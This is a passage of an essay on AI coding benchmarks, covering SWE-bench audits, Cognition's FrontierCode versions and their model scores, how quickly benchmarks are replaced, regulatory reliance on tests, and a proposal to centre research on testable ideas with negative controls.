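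These audits make the top score suspicious. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 solved tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but the audits found too few of these to explain the number easily. Lucky guesses, memorisation and copying could account for the rest.

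The coding company Cognition released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The tasks cover about three times as many programming languages as those in SWE-bench Pro. For each task, the maintainer lists problems that would stop a patch from being merged, such as a fault, an unnecessary change to other files or an agent-written test that doesn't detect the bug. A patch that has any of these problems scores zero. Otherwise it gets a weighted score that also reflects readability and style, which another language model often judges.

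In one task, an agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of long warnings and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of those warnings, so the patch scored zero. That is a real weakness, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch, since the maintainers who reviewed fixes for METR rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

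Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) in October. It draws tasks, including security fixes, from 55 per cent more projects than the previous version and has 43 per cent more of the rules that can reduce a score to zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8, and Kimi K3 came last of eight models with 17.7. The same eight had all scored between 43.9 and 54.6 on the previous version, so the new one separates them much better. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth, which is some evidence that the company did not design the test to favour its product.

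### Does replacing the benchmark help?

Parsing researchers used the same newspaper test for well over a decade, and translation researchers used BLEU for two decades. SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred test for 18 months, and SWE-bench Pro for about five months. When benchmarks change this quickly, a method that suits only one of them has little time to crowd out its rivals. Benchmarks also stopped being useful before 2022, but often slowly and without anyone formally retiring them.

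Companies also quote several tests now. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on four tests, including DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks for agents working from a command line. Four of the models show how much the choice matters:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
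| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |

SWE-2 is level with Fable 5.1 on the first test, ahead on the next two, and scores less than half as high on the last. Cognition opened its announcement with the FrontierCode result and said that SWE-2 was within a point of Fable 5.1 and 64 per cent cheaper. Publishing several scores therefore reduces the influence of a single number only among people who read beyond the opening to the full table.

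The replacements have also kept much of the original experiment. SWE-bench Pro, like SWE-bench, takes its tasks from the histories of software projects, and OpenAI found many of the same faults in both. FrontierCode made a larger change by redefining what counts as a good patch. But in all three, an agent receives a written request, works alone and submits once. METR suggests measuring how long people and agents take to reach a finished patch when each can revise it after criticism. None of the three benchmarks measures this, although it is closer to how programmers use agents.

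Replacing benchmarks quickly also creates problems. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours of maintainers' time, which few universities could pay for. Cognition keeps the tasks private and offers to evaluate models for their makers. A student with a new training method can still download Verified for free, so papers might keep using a test that companies have abandoned. Regulators also need stable tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* points out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including one for identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A rule written around Verified in 2025 would have been out of date within about a year.

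### Ideas instead of scores

Another response is to stop treating scores as the main product of research. In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that a paper start with an idea about how models work. The researcher then derives a signature, a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and designs an experiment to look for it, including a negative control in which the pattern should be absent. The experiment succeeds if it shows whether the pattern is there, whatever the effect on a leaderboard. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that this would also help researchers with little money, because a small experiment can settle a precise question and reviewers would have less reason to demand tests on the largest models.

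In the original SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues suspected that irrelevant code distracts models, in which case a model should solve more tasks when it sees less code. Claude 2 resolved 1.96 per cent of the tasks when a search program chose the files, 4.8 per cent when it saw only the files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9 per cent when they cut those files down to the lines around the changes. The pass rate rose as predicted, but the shorter input may have helped by showing the model where the bug was, and they had no control for that. A higher pass rate alone can't separate the two explanations, but an experiment that shortened the input without revealing the bug's location could.

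Diaz-Rodriguez also presents objections to the proposal. Many researchers regard shared benchmarks as flawed but indispensable for coordinating their work. They also worry that someone who designs a test for a favourite idea may unconsciously tune it until the results support the idea, whereas a gain on a common benchmark is harder to manipulate and easier for others to judge. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that a tailored experiment can be just as rigorous if researchers state the expected pattern in advance and add negative controls.

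That reply depends on researchers committing to a prediction before they see the results, which a reader usually can't verify. The case for shared tests is also conditional. Verified helped keep claims honest because anyone could inspect its tasks, and METR and OpenAI found faults by doing so. But because the tasks were public, their solutions also ended up in the models' training data. FrontierCode keeps its tasks secret, which protects against this but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited Verified and Pro. Epoch AI's page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels it "Not enough info".
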